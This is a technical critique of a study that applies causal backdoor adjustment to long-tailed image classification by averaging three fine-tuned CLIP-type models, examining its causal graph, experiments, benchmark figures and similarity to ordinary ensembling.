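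The graph also has no arrow from U to Y or from C to B. The first omission is sensible if Y is a prediction, because a prediction can't depend on features the model doesn't compute. The second is harder to defend, because the network that captured heads but not bodies also computes the representation. In the nearest-neighbour tests, logit adjustment left the network's features almost unchanged, so "balanced" describes the classifier better than it describes B.

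Earlier causal work on long-tailed data used other confounders. Chen and colleagues describe one paper that used momentum, the running average of past updates that steers each training step, and another that used the domain the data came from. Their choice of the incomplete semantic factor reflects their interest in what a model retains from pre-training.

### The backdoor path and its instability

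Two paths in the graph lead from X to Y. The path X → B → Y follows the arrows forwards and carries the effect that the adjustment should keep. The other, X ← C → Y, is a backdoor path. C is not a descendant of X, and holding C fixed blocks the backdoor path, so C meets both conditions of the backdoor criterion. The backdoor formula therefore applies if the graph is right. Chen and colleagues estimate the formula's result by averaging several fine-tuned models.

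They call the path through C unstable because a part that is enough to separate dogs from the other classes in training may be covered in a test image. They argue that a better model would learn the causal relationship between image and label, which should hold in both training and testing.

Only the link between C and X is unstable, because the share of pictures that show the part the model needs can change. According to the paper, OpenCLIP relies on heads whatever the test pictures look like, so the link from C to Y stays the same. In the numerical example of the backdoor formula, too, only the link between C and X changed in the new setting, but the two cases are parallel only if C really is a common cause of X and Y.

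### Heatmaps and covered dogs

The first evidence comes from heatmaps that Chen and colleagues made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, after fine-tuning the models with cross-entropy and with logit adjustment. The heatmaps centred on a dog's head for OpenCLIP and on its body for MetaCLIP.

A heatmap shows where a model's evidence seems to lie but not what would happen without it, so the occlusion test used four pictures of dogs with either the head or the body covered. OpenCLIP tended to lose confidence without the head, while MetaCLIP was more sensitive to the body. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model had captured before fine-tuning.

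The test used only four pictures, and covering an equal area of background would have been a useful control. But even a larger test of this kind would not show confounding. Covering a dog's head sets part of X from outside, which is what the do-operation describes. This cuts every arrow into X, so no association can flow along X ← C → Y. The fall in OpenCLIP's confidence is therefore an effect of the image on the prediction and belongs to P(Y | do(X)). The test shows that the two models use different parts of the image, but it gives no reason to regard this difference as a bias in the estimate of X's effect.

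Chen and colleagues also compare P(Y | X) with P(Y | do(X)) on the four pictures and take the differences as direct evidence of confounding bias. For the fourth picture, the values are 0.1031 and 0.5742. The first presumably comes from a single model and the second from their adjustment, which combines several models. If so, the two values would differ whenever the models disagreed, whatever the reason. The comparison assumes that the adjustment yields P(Y | do(X)), so it cannot also confirm the graph that justifies the adjustment.

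### The experiment with generated heads and bodies

Chen and colleagues ran a larger experiment meant to establish the arrow from C to Y. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate pictures of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, dogs and trucks. Each prompt asked for a photo of only one part. For animals, the part was the head (C = 0) or the body (C = 1). For vehicles, it was the front or the rear, which the prompts called "head" and "tail".

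They built a balanced dataset with 50 pictures of each part and a skewed one with 90 pictures where C = 0 and 10 where C = 1, apparently in every class. Each dataset had a training version and a test version. They trained a ResNet-32, a small image network, from scratch on each training set and evaluated it on both test sets.

The network trained on balanced data performed about equally well on the balanced and skewed tests, while the one trained on skewed data did worse on the balanced test. Chen and colleagues interpret the first network as an estimate of P(Y | do(X)) and the second as an estimate of P(Y | X), and conclude that C is a confounder.

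The published design doesn't support this conclusion. (This is an inference from the description, and nobody seems to have tested it by rerunning the experiment.) The 90/10 mix is stated once for all six classes. If every class has it, a picture of a head is as likely to show a dog as any of the other five, and so is a picture of a body:

P(dog | C = 0) = P(dog | C = 1) = 1/6.

The part a picture shows gives no information about its class, so the skewed training set contains no correlation between C and the label that a network could learn by mistake.

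A simpler explanation for the drop is that the network had nine times as many examples of one part as of the other. Let a₀ be its accuracy on pictures with C = 0 and a₁ its accuracy on pictures with C = 1. Then

accuracy on the skewed test = 0.9a₀ + 0.1a₁,

accuracy on the balanced test = 0.5a₀ + 0.5a₁,

and the difference is 0.4(a₀ − a₁). If the network recognised 80 per cent of heads and 50 per cent of bodies, it would score 77 per cent on the skewed test and 65 on the balanced one. The drop means only that the network did better on the part it had seen more often. After balanced training, a₀ and a₁ would be about equal, and the difference between the tests would vanish. This accounts for the whole reported pattern without any confounding.

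#### Scarce parts and spurious correlations

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give definitions that separate the two explanations. They describe an image by its core features, which identify the class, and by attributes such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a class into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

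A spurious correlation makes the middle ratio much larger than 1 in the training data but not in the test data, so the attribute raises the probability of the class. Attribute imbalance means that some attributes are much rarer than others in the training data but not in the test data. Class imbalance affects the last factor.

If the part shown counts as the attribute, the ratio in the skewed set is 0.9/0.9 = 1 for heads and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for bodies. By these definitions, the experiment has attribute imbalance but no spurious correlation. With these ratios, an optimal classifier for the skewed distribution would not favour one class over another because of the part shown, so the drop has to come from learning with few examples.

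*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) treats this as a separate cause of failure, which can occur without any spurious correlation. Rare kinds of image have little influence on the training loss, so a network may never learn to classify them. One of the paper's training sets, which closely resembles the skewed one, has 4,500 pictures of airplanes and automobiles and only 500 of birds and horses. The task is to separate air from land. Vehicles outnumber animals nine to one, but being a vehicle does not help predict whether something belongs to the air or the land. In the paper's spurious-correlation design, by contrast, 88 per cent of the cats are indoors and 88 per cent of the dogs are outdoors. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the ratio for cats indoors is 0.88/0.50 = 1.76, so the location does predict the animal.

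The generated pictures could test for confounding if the mix differed between classes, for example 90 per cent heads for dogs but 10 per cent for cats. A head would then be evidence for "dog", and a network that had learned this would tend to mistake cats' heads for dogs and dogs' bodies for cats. Scarcity alone should also cause errors on the rare part, but not consistently in that direction. Another test could keep the 90/10 mix in every class and generate more pictures. With 9,000 heads and 1,000 bodies per class, a drop in accuracy caused by scarcity should shrink.

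The diagnosis affects the choice of remedy. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that the methods helped with some kinds of shift but not others. More pictures of dogs' bodies would help a network that has seen too few of them, but would not help it separate dogs from grass if every additional dog stood on a lawn.

#### Balancing the parts is not an intervention on the image

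Training on the balanced set doesn't estimate P(Y | do(X)) either. An intervention on X would cut the arrow from C to X. Balancing changes how common each value of C is but leaves the arrow in place, since a prompt for a dog's head still produces a dog's head.

The formula also fails here because the data violate positivity. Each picture shows one part, so the picture determines C, and no picture of a head occurs in the stratum of bodies (C = 1). P(y | x, C = 1) is therefore undefined when x is a picture of a head. This problem affects the balanced set as much as the skewed one.

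The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the mix of parts in the training data affects which pictures a network later recognises. If pre-training works the same way, a model that has seen mostly dogs' heads should be worse at recognising their bodies. This suggests that incomplete semantic factors exist, but it does not show whether they are confounders.

### Two meanings of the captured factor

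A more basic problem with the graph is that Chen and colleagues' published definitions also use C in two senses. C records which part of an object a generated picture shows, but in the adjustment each value of C corresponds to a pre-trained model. The arrows connected to C make sense only if it has both meanings at once.

| Meaning of C | D influences C | C influences the images | C influences the prediction other than through the image |
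|---|---|---|---|
| The part of the object that a picture shows | No | Yes | No |
| The part of the class that a model has learned to detect | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the first meaning, a visible head helps determine the pixels, so C → X holds. But the class frequencies in OpenCLIP's pre-training data do not affect whether a photograph in ImageNet-LT shows a dog's head, so D → C fails. The direct arrow from C to the prediction also fails, because once training has fixed the weights, the network receives only the image, and a head can affect the output only through the pixels. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) instead uses a hidden common cause to link the relevant feature of an image to other features, and those features affect the prediction only through the image and the representation that the model computes from it.

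Under the second meaning, D → C and C → Y are plausible, since pre-training shapes the features and the features shape the prediction. But C → X no longer holds, because what a model can detect has no effect on photographs that other people took and collected. In the main experiments, CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP all adapt to the same fine-tuning images, so swapping one model for another changes C but not X.

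A confounder needs both arrows of the fork, and neither meaning provides both. One could try to restore the path by adding a common cause further back, such as photographers' habits, which might influence the pictures in both the pre-training data and the fine-tuning set. If people mostly photograph the heads of some animal, a model will learn heads, and later pictures will show heads too. The path would then run X ← habits → D → C → Y, and adjusting for C would block it.

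This version is more plausible, but a common cause produces a correlation only if it varies. For a single class, much the same habits shaped the training data of all three models, since they all learned from pictures on the web. Habits do vary between classes, so they could create a correlation across classes between how pictures look and what models detect. Showing this would require measurements of many classes, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

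### Predictions, annotations and true labels

The meaning of Y also changes. In the graph, Y is the model's predicted label distribution, and the arrow C → Y relies on that. But the stated aim is to learn the causal effect between images and labels and to estimate the correct class probabilities on the test set. There Y is the true label, and the arrow no longer holds, because a model's preference for heads doesn't affect whether an animal is a dog.

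If Y is the prediction of a fixed network, then P(Y | x) = P(Y | do(x)), because the network gives the same output for the same pixels whether the picture came from a dataset or an experimenter made it. If Y is the label a human annotator chose after looking at the picture, the head can influence the label only through what the annotator saw. In both cases, the head affects Y only through X.

If Y is the animal's actual species, the direction of the arrows matters. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) studies tasks in which the label causes the image, as an illness causes the shadow on a scan. Editing the scan would not change the illness. If species and image are related in the same way, changing the pixels has no effect on Y, and P(Y | do(x)) is the base rate of the class. The paper also uses separate variables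 for the raw pixels, the learned features, the confounder and the label, which makes it harder to confuse them.

Bin Qin and Jiangmeng Li, two of the researchers behind the disputed graph, had already urged a similar separation in the coloured-digit study. There, Qin and colleagues criticise earlier causal graphs for overlooking the difference between how data arises and how a network learns a representation of it. The graph in that study has arrows from the image to the features that a network learns, and it keeps the true label separate from the prediction. The disputed graph has an arrow in the opposite direction, from the captured factor to the image, and a single Y instead of a separate label and prediction.

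### Factors that generate an image and information decoded from it

The survey by Liu and colleagues distinguishes the latent factors that generate an image from the information that a model decodes from it. A dog's body is a generating factor because it partly determines how the photograph looks. The network activity that responds to the body is decoded information, which exists only after the network has processed the photograph. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from the body to the photograph and another from the photograph to the decoded information.

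In the survey's main graph, C stands for the causal features that generate the image, such as a turtle's shell, and a second factor stands for features such as the background. Both have arrows to X, but the true label depends only on C. The path X ← C → Y exists in this graph, and it carries everything that a classifier needs. Once C is known, the image adds nothing about the label, so P(y | x, c) = P(y | c), and the backdoor formula becomes

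Σ_c P(y | c) P(c) = P(y).

Adjusting for the features that define a class removes the connection that makes recognition possible, so with six equally common classes, every picture would get a probability of 1/6 for each class. In Liu and colleagues' graph, the confounder is instead the background, which distorts the relationship between the causal features and the image.

They point out that researchers who use backdoor adjustment on images have usually assumed, without stating it, that C is decoded information. The graph then contains the chain X → C → Y, and an unwanted factor, such as the background, influences both X and Y and satisfies the backdoor criterion. Other examples of this factor are each person's habitual way of moving the face, in work on recognising facial movements, and the tendency of certain objects to appear together, in work on locating objects in images.

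The part of a class that a model has captured is closer to decoded information than to a generating factor. In the chain X → C → Y, it is a descendant of X and lies on the path that the adjustment should preserve. The first condition of the backdoor criterion, which excludes descendants of X, therefore rules it out as an adjustment variable. C looks like a confounder only because Chen and colleagues combine an arrow that fits generating factors with a variable that behaves mostly like decoded information.

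Accuracy figures are unlikely to show which graph is right. Liu and colleagues compare their main graph with one in which the background directly causes the label. They note that a model given only images and labels cannot distinguish the two. Choosing between such graphs requires knowing how the data arose or running an experiment that changes one variable at a time.

### The head as evidence

Even with a sound graph, it would not be obvious that a classifier should ignore a dog's head. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) defines spurious attributes as partly predictive of the class but causally irrelevant to it, and a dog's head is causally relevant to its class.

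An invented example shows what removing its influence would mean. Let C record whether a dog's head is visible, and let X be the rest of the picture, so that the formula can be applied without C being part of X. Suppose the rest is a blurred brown shape. With a dog's head attached, the probability of "dog" is 0.99, and without one it is 0.30. Dogs' heads are visible in 10 per cent of all pictures. For a picture with the head in plain view, an ordinary classifier should answer 0.99. The backdoor formula gives

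0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37.

Backdoor adjustment weights the cases with and without a head by how common each is overall, ignoring that this picture has a head in it. That would be reasonable for a background that changes from one setting to the next, but here the head is the best evidence available.

### A reading without confounding

One idea in the graph survives these objections. If we let C describe only what a particular model can detect, and drop the arrow from C to X, the prediction depends separately on the picture and on which model the developer happened to pick. A classifier built on OpenCLIP may fail on dogs with hidden heads, while one built on MetaCLIP may fail on dogs with hidden bodies. Nothing about the dog justifies this difference, so it seems reasonable to want a prediction that doesn't depend on the choice of model.

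Under this reading C and X are independent, since every model receives the same pictures. Then P(c | x) = P(c), and the formula for the intervention coincides with the ordinary law of probability:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c) = P(y | x).

There is no backdoor path to block, so there is no confounding bias to remove. The sum is the average prediction over the models the developer might have picked. Suppose a model that relies on heads gives a picture with a hidden head a probability of 0.2 for "dog", and a model that relies on bodies gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the average is 0.55, whichever model the developer would have chosen.

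In the fork, P(c) was the overall frequency of a factor in the world, which could in principle be estimated from data. Here it is the weight given to each model, and someone has to choose both the weights and the models. Averaging also doesn't make up for features that every model misses. If none of the models responds to a dog's tail, a picture in which only the tail is visible will get a low score from each, so the average will be low too.

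## Backdoor adjustment by averaging several fine-tuned models

Chen and colleagues treat each pre-trained model as one value of C, so they can compute the backdoor formula by averaging the predictions of several models. Their derivation depends on the causal graph and several approximations.

### From the backdoor formula to an average

The starting point is the general formula,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c).

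In the graph, the balanced representation B lies between the image and the prediction. The law of total probability brings it in:

P(y | x, c) = Σ_b P(y | b, x, c) P(b | x, c).

The graph simplifies both factors on the right. The only forward path from X to Y runs through B, so for given b and c the image adds nothing, and P(y | b, x, c) = P(y | b, c). No arrow runs from C to B, so for a given image c adds nothing about the representation, and P(b | x, c) = P(b | x). Substituting both gives the first line of Chen and colleagues' own version:

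P(y | do(x)) = Σ_b Σ_c P(y | b, c) P(c) P(b | x).

The sum over b then collapses. Each image has one representation, b(x), so P(b | x) is 1 for that representation and 0 for all others:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | b(x), c) P(c).

Chen and colleagues justify this step by calling the mapping from images to representations injective, which means that no two images share a representation. But the step requires each image to have only one representation. A trained network meets this condition because it computes the same output whenever it receives the same pixels. The sum would remain if a developer fed the network several crops of each image. With five equally weighted crops, P(b | x) would be 1/5 for each, and the formula would average over crops as well as values of C.

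Two substitutions remain. Chen and colleagues set P(c) = 1/M for simplicity, where M is the number of values of C. Since nobody could go through every possible incomplete semantic factor, they also let one foundation model stand in for each value. With CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, M is 3, and the result is

P(y | do(x)) ≈ ⅓ [p_CLIP(y | x) + p_OpenCLIP(y | x) + p_MetaCLIP(y | x)],

where each p is the output of one fine-tuned model.

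The formula contains a single representation, b(x), but three networks compute three different representations of the same image. The graph doesn't allow for this because it has no arrow from C to B. Adding that arrow fixes the mismatch. It also creates a new path, X ← C → B → Y, but holding C fixed blocks that path too, so the backdoor formula still applies with b_c(x) in place of b(x). The revised graph and formula describe Chen and colleagues' computation more accurately than the published ones.

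### Training and prediction

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the weights of a CLIP image encoder (the ViT-B/16 size), add AdaptFormer modules, and attach a classifier that starts from the text vectors of the class names.
2. Train the modules and the classifier with the logit-adjusted loss, which corrects for class frequencies in the fine-tuning data. Training takes 10 passes through ImageNet-LT or Places365-LT and 20 through iNaturalist2018.
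3. Repeat both steps separately for OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP.
4. Run each test image through all three models, average the three probabilities for each class, and choose the class with the highest average.

The models share no information during training, and the training loss has no term for C. Nobody has to identify which parts of a class each model has captured. The adjustment happens entirely in the fourth step.

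With a single model (M = 1), the procedure is essentially LIFT, which Shi and colleagues built from the same components. On ImageNet-LT, Chen and colleagues' single CLIP model scored 80.25, 76.05 and 71.53 per cent on D-Many, D-Medium and D-Few, and LIFT scored 80.2, 76.1 and 71.5.

The derivation requires averaging the models' probabilities. Averaging their logits instead would give the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The two averages often choose the same class, but with the geometric mean, a single model that gives a class a probability near zero can bring its combined probability close to zero. With an ordinary average of three models, that class can still have a probability of up to two thirds.

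### A dog with a hidden body

A hypothetical example shows how the average can correct a mistake. The classes are dog, wolf and fox, and a photograph shows a dog's head, with the body hidden behind a fence.

| | Dog | Wolf | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-focused model | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Body-focused model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Third model | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

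The body-focused model alone would predict "wolf", while the average correctly predicts "dog". The head-focused model alone would also predict "dog", with higher confidence than the average.

The correction depends on how strongly each model favours one class over the other. The head-focused model puts dog 0.65 ahead of wolf, the third model puts it 0.10 ahead, and the body-focused model puts it 0.20 behind. The total is positive, so the combined prediction is dog. If the head-focused model had instead given 0.40 to dog, 0.35 to wolf and 0.25 to fox, the averages would have been 0.38 for dog and 0.40 for wolf. The combined prediction would then have been wrong, even though two of the three models ranked dog first.

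### Results on the long-tailed benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared the average with other methods that use a vision transformer. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

| | Places365-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three models | 53.01 | 79.57 | 82.01 |
| LIFT | 51.5 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| VL-LTR | 50.1 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| GML | – | 78.0 | – |
| RAC | 47.2 | – | 80.2 |

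The last three methods use extra data. VL-LTR adds image-text pairs from the web during fine-tuning, GML also relies on auxiliary data, and RAC looks up related examples in an external collection. The average of three models beat the strongest competitor on each dataset, by 1.51 points over LIFT on Places365-LT, 1.57 over GML on ImageNet-LT and 1.81 over RAC on iNaturalist2018.

The mean of those margins is 1.63 points, slightly below the "about 1.67%" in Chen and colleagues' abstract. In the text, they report a lead of 1.91 points over RAC, and using that figure would explain most of the difference. The mean gain over LIFT, which uses the same training recipe, is 2.33 points.

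Single-model methods have since made smaller gains. *CUE* (2026), which adds labels for related concepts to each training image, reached 77.4 per cent on ImageNet-LT, 51.7 on Places365-LT and 79.6 on iNaturalist2018. These scores are 0.2 to 0.5 points above LIFT and well below the three-model average.

If averaging fills gaps caused by a lack of images, classes with few images should gain the most. The next table shows the gain over LIFT in percentage points for each group of classes.

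| | D-Many | D-Medium | D-Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365-LT | 1.22 | 1.42 | 2.04 |
| ImageNet-LT | 2.01 | 2.65 | 3.49 |
| iNaturalist2018 | 9.90 | 2.67 | 1.26 |

The first two datasets fit the expectation, but on iNaturalist2018 the order is reversed. Averaging raised D-Many accuracy there from 72.4 to 82.30 per cent. LIFT is unusually weak on these classes. Chen and Su note that fine-tuned foundation models can do slightly worse than networks trained from scratch on this dataset's head classes, and point to its thousands of finely divided species. LiVT, a vision transformer trained without a CLIP-type model, scored 78.9 per cent on D-Many.

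A gain of almost ten points is still hard to attribute to averaging, which added only 1 to 2 points for the head classes of the other datasets. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on iNaturalist2018, the choice of loss had an effect of about this size. With five-crop averaging, LIFT scored 74.0 on head classes with the logit-adjusted loss and 82.1 with plain cross-entropy, but cross-entropy lowered tail accuracy from 82.2 to 72.0. Chen and colleagues' average does well on both head and tail classes, so a weaker logit adjustment would not explain the gain either. Scores for their three separate models on this dataset would show how much of the gain existed before averaging, but their ablations cover only ImageNet-LT and Places365-LT.

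### One, two and three models

The main ablation varies M on ImageNet-LT. The group scores below are from Chen and colleagues. The overall column is the average of these scores, weighted by the number of classes in each group (385, 479 and 136), and it matches any overall scores they published to within 0.01 points.

| Models averaged | D-Many | D-Medium | D-Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.25 | 76.05 | 71.53 | 77.1 |
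| OpenCLIP | 79.94 | 76.17 | 71.70 | 77.0 |
| MetaCLIP | 80.45 | 77.06 | 72.64 | 77.8 |
| CLIP and OpenCLIP | 81.65 | 77.99 | 73.91 | 78.8 |
| CLIP and MetaCLIP | 81.86 | 78.26 | 74.33 | 79.1 |
| OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP | 81.64 | 78.02 | 74.08 | 78.9 |
| All three | 82.21 | 78.75 | 74.99 | 79.6 |

Every pair of models beats every single model in all three groups, and all three together beat every pair. Going from one model to two adds 1.7 points on average, and the third adds another 0.6. The three together are 2.5 points better than CLIP alone but 1.8 better than MetaCLIP alone, so part of the gain over CLIP comes from including a stronger model.

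The full set gains 1.96 points over CLIP alone on D-Many, 2.70 on D-Medium and 3.46 on D-Few. Chen and colleagues stress the large gain on the rarest classes, but those classes also had the most errors to correct. CLIP alone misclassified 19.75 per cent of D-Many images and 28.47 per cent of D-Few images. Averaging removed about 10 per cent of the D-Many errors and 12 per cent of the D-Few errors, so the proportional benefit is only slightly larger for rare classes.

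The pairs also allow a rough check on the idea that the models contribute different parts of a class. Combining OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, whose heatmaps centred on the dog's head and body, improved on the mean of the two models by 1.5 points. The gain was 1.7 points for CLIP with MetaCLIP and 1.8 for CLIP with OpenCLIP. These differences are small and come from one dataset, but they give no sign that the contrast between the heatmaps makes OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP an especially useful pair.

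The pattern also held when Chen and colleagues repeated the ablation with visual prompt tuning, which trains prompts instead of AdaptFormer modules. On ImageNet-LT, the three models together scored 81.09, 78.37 and 74.16 per cent on the D-groups, 2.5, 3.0 and 2.9 points above CLIP alone.

On Places365-LT, the prompt-tuned models gained less. The full set scored 51.97, 53.26 and 51.34, against 51.45, 51.53 and 50.68 for OpenCLIP alone. Adding MetaCLIP to CLIP and OpenCLIP raised accuracy on the rarest classes (D-Few) only from 51.33 to 51.34.

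### Accuracy on classes that were rare in pre-training

Chen and colleagues designed the adjustment for parameter imbalance, so the P-groups test it more directly than the D-groups do. They report results for Places365-LT, grouping classes by their estimated frequency in CLIP's pre-training data. Within P-Few, the average of three models beat a single model with logit adjustment by 1.32 points on classes that were also in D-Many, 1.42 on those in D-Medium and 1.50 on those in D-Few. They conclude that backdoor adjustment relieves parameter imbalance.

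Accuracy on these classes rose, but the imbalance between the P-groups can hardly have changed. P-Few, the group of classes that were rare in pre-training, gained between 1.32 and 1.50 points as a whole. Accuracy over all classes rose by about as much, from LIFT's 51.5 to 53.01. With a single fine-tuned CLIP model and a correction for training frequencies, P-Many was 30.6 points ahead of P-Few. Chen and colleagues report improvements in every group, so even if P-Many gained almost nothing, the gap would still be about 29 points.

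Grouping classes by CLIP's frequencies also somewhat favours the method in this test. Some classes in CLIP's P-Few group may be more common in the pre-training data of OpenCLIP or MetaCLIP, so adding those models should especially help these classes. Even so, P-Few classes gained no more than the other classes.

### Heatmaps of the combined prediction

Chen and colleagues also made heatmaps for the averaged prediction. For the dog, the highlighted area covers both the head, which OpenCLIP used, and the body, which MetaCLIP used. For a bird, it covers the head, wings and tail, and for a truck, the whole vehicle. They interpret this as a more complete understanding of the object.

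The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so if one model's score depends on the head and another's on the body, the combined score depends on both. A gradient-based heatmap of the average would therefore tend to cover both parts even if no single model had learned anything new. The model that relied on the head still misses most of the body. The heatmaps do indicate that the models rely on partly different evidence, which is useful when one of the parts is out of view.

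### What the adjustment costs

Each image has to pass through every model, so computation grows in proportion to M. Chen and colleagues' count of operations rises from 239.06 for one model to 478.13 for two and 717.19 for three. On ImageNet-LT, the second model adds about 1.7 points, and the third adds about 0.6 for the same extra computation.

Training several models still takes little compute. Shi and colleagues needed 2 minutes and 40 seconds to train with AdaptFormer for one pass through ImageNet-LT on an Nvidia A800 graphics processor. At that speed, training three models for ten passes each would take about 80 minutes. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on a single RTX A40 and say that 24 gigabytes of memory is normally enough.

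The small number of trained parameters can make the method seem smaller than it is. The figure of 0.54 million, for Places365-LT, includes only the added modules, which have 0.18 million parameters in each of the three networks. It excludes the classifiers, which have 365 × 768 weights each, or about 0.84 million in total. Using the method also requires storing the frozen weights of three image encoders, about 257 million in total.

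A developer could instead use the extra computation to run one model on several crops of each test image. Shi and colleagues did this with LIFT, averaging the logits from five crops, and raised accuracy to 78.3 per cent on ImageNet-LT, 52.2 per cent on Places365-LT and 80.4 per cent on iNaturalist2018. The three-model average is more accurate by 1.3, 0.8 and 1.6 points, respectively. Using five crops requires five passes per image at test time but only one trained model.

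With the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP as its encoder, LIFT reached 82.4, 53.4 and 84.4 per cent, above the average of three smaller models on all three datasets. Based on layer sizes, a pass through this encoder takes roughly four to five times as much computation as a pass through ViT-B/16, so the comparison somewhat favours the larger model.

Changing the pre-training data can also help without averaging. On iNaturalist2018, Shi and colleagues later reported 79.2 per cent for LIFT+ with CLIP and 81.1 per cent with a network of the same size pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a large labelled image collection. The second score, from a single network, is within a percentage point of the three-model average.

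In their later work on medical images, Chen and Su combine two predictions from a single network. One uses the final layer and ordinary cross-entropy, and the other uses a mixture of the last two layers and the logit-adjusted loss. The two predictions share most of their steps, so combining them takes little extra computation. This method and their earlier one have no benchmark in common, so their accuracies can't be compared.

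### Where the average departs from the formula

Even if one accepts the causal graph, there is reason to doubt that the computed average equals P(y | do(x)). The formula uses the probability of a label among cases with a given image and a given value of C. In the invented table that illustrated the formula, this probability was a frequency, such as 15 of 50 cases. Chen and colleagues' strata contain no cases, because CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are all fine-tuned on the same images and labels, and none on a subpopulation in which C has a particular value.

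The three outputs are better described as three estimates of one quantity, the probability of a label given the image. They differ because the models make different errors. With unlimited data and flexible enough networks, the estimates would converge, and averaging them would change nothing. But probabilities in genuine strata, such as the 0.90 and 0.30 in that table, can differ even with unlimited data.

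A model's output also depends on choices that have no counterpart in a population. LIFT multiplies a cosine similarity by a fixed scale to get each logit, and Shi and colleagues chose a scale of 25 because it worked well. A larger scale tends to make the model more confident, which gives it more influence on the average. Doubling the logits of the body-focused model in the dog example would change its probabilities from 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.24, 0.66 and 0.11. The model would still rank the classes in the same order, but dog's lead over wolf in the average would shrink from 0.18 to 0.11.

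Three models also cannot represent all values of C. If a dog had only four parts that a model might capture, there would be 15 combinations of one or more parts, and three models could cover at most three of them. CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP are similar too, since they share an architecture and a training objective and all learn from captioned web images. On ImageNet-LT, adding the third model still improved accuracy by 0.6 points, so the average had not converged by M = 3.

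The equal weights are another assumption, since the three models don't come from a population in which anyone could measure P(c). The choice of weights can change the predicted class. With weights of 0.1 for the head-focused model, 0.6 for the body-focused one and 0.3 for the third, the example gives 0.40 for dog and 0.42 for wolf.

Tuning the weights on validation data might improve accuracy, but it would not make them estimates of P(c). Letting them vary with the image would depart further from the adjustment formula. Chen and Su's method does this for the two layers it mixes, giving each layer a weight between one quarter and three quarters, depending on the image. This is sensible for prediction, but a weight that depends on x acts as P(c | x) instead of P(c), so the weighted sum becomes the ordinary P(y | x) that the adjustment was meant to replace.

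Chen and colleagues don't check positivity, the requirement that every image can occur in every stratum. In a table of counts, a violation is easy to see because it leaves an empty cell. A neural network that represents one value of C hides the violation, because it returns probabilities for any input, even a kind of picture that never occurred with that value.

The formula also leaves out U, the part of a class that a model has missed. In Chen and colleagues' graph this is harmless, because U influences the image but not Y. It becomes a problem if Y is the true label, as their stated aim implies. A dog's body helps to determine both how the photograph looks and whether "dog" is the right label, so X ← U → Y is a second backdoor path. To block both paths, the sum would have to run over the two factors together:

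P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c Σ_u P(y | x, c, u) P(c, u).

Using several models leaves fewer parts of the class uncaptured. For example, OpenCLIP misses the body (which puts the body in U), but MetaCLIP captures it (which puts it in C). If all three models miss a part, none of them can supply P(y | x, c, u) for that part.

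## Whether the gain comes from causal adjustment or from combining models

The method's final step takes a plain average of three classifiers' probabilities, which makes it an ensemble, a predictor that combines several models. Ensembles usually beat their members even without causal adjustment, so the gains of 1.5 to 2.9 points over LIFT might come from ensembling alone.

### The same average without a causal graph

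Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, describe the standard recipe. A developer trains one network design several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and averages the output probabilities. The usual justification is Bayesian. The data leave the best weights w uncertain, so a prediction should average over all the weights that fit:

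p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw ≈ (1/N) Σ_n p(y | x, w_n).

Replacing w with c in the sum on the right gives the sum that Chen and colleagues compute. The interpretation differs, because each w_n is one guess at the best weights, while each c is supposed to be one value of a common cause of image and label.

The causal interpretation could still be correct despite this match, because every backdoor adjustment is a weighted average, which can estimate a causal effect if the assumed causal graph is correct. But higher accuracy alone isn't evidence for that interpretation, because ordinary ensembling would also produce it.

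### Networks that learn different parts by chance

Partial features can arise without any pre-training. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) explain the success of ensembles by multi-view data, in which any one of several features is enough to identify a class. A car, for example, is recognisable by its wheels, headlights or windows.

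In their thought experiment each class has two features. Both appear in 80 per cent of the pictures, only the first in 10 per cent, and only the second in the other 10 per cent. Training then goes as follows:

1. The network quickly learns one of the two features, depending on its random starting weights. This is enough to classify 90 per cent of the training pictures.
2. Those pictures now contribute almost nothing to the gradient.
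3. The network memorises the remaining 10 per cent from incidental noise, because they are too few to teach it the second feature.

A network that learns only one of the two features reaches 100 per cent accuracy in training and 90 per cent on new pictures. A second network with a different random start has an even chance of learning the other feature. The probability that all the networks learn the same feature is 1/4 for three networks and 1/512 for ten. If one network with the right feature is enough to classify a picture correctly, three networks would average 97.5 per cent accuracy on new pictures.

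Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network. If μ is the share of one-feature pictures, a single network's error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, and the error of a large enough ensemble is at most 0.01μ. In experiments on CIFAR-100, ten ResNet-34 networks that differed only in their seeds had an average accuracy of 71.66 per cent individually and 76.85 per cent as an ensemble. Heatmaps for pictures of cars showed that the ten networks relied on different parts of the car. On artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, which has no such parts, ensembles generally did not improve accuracy.

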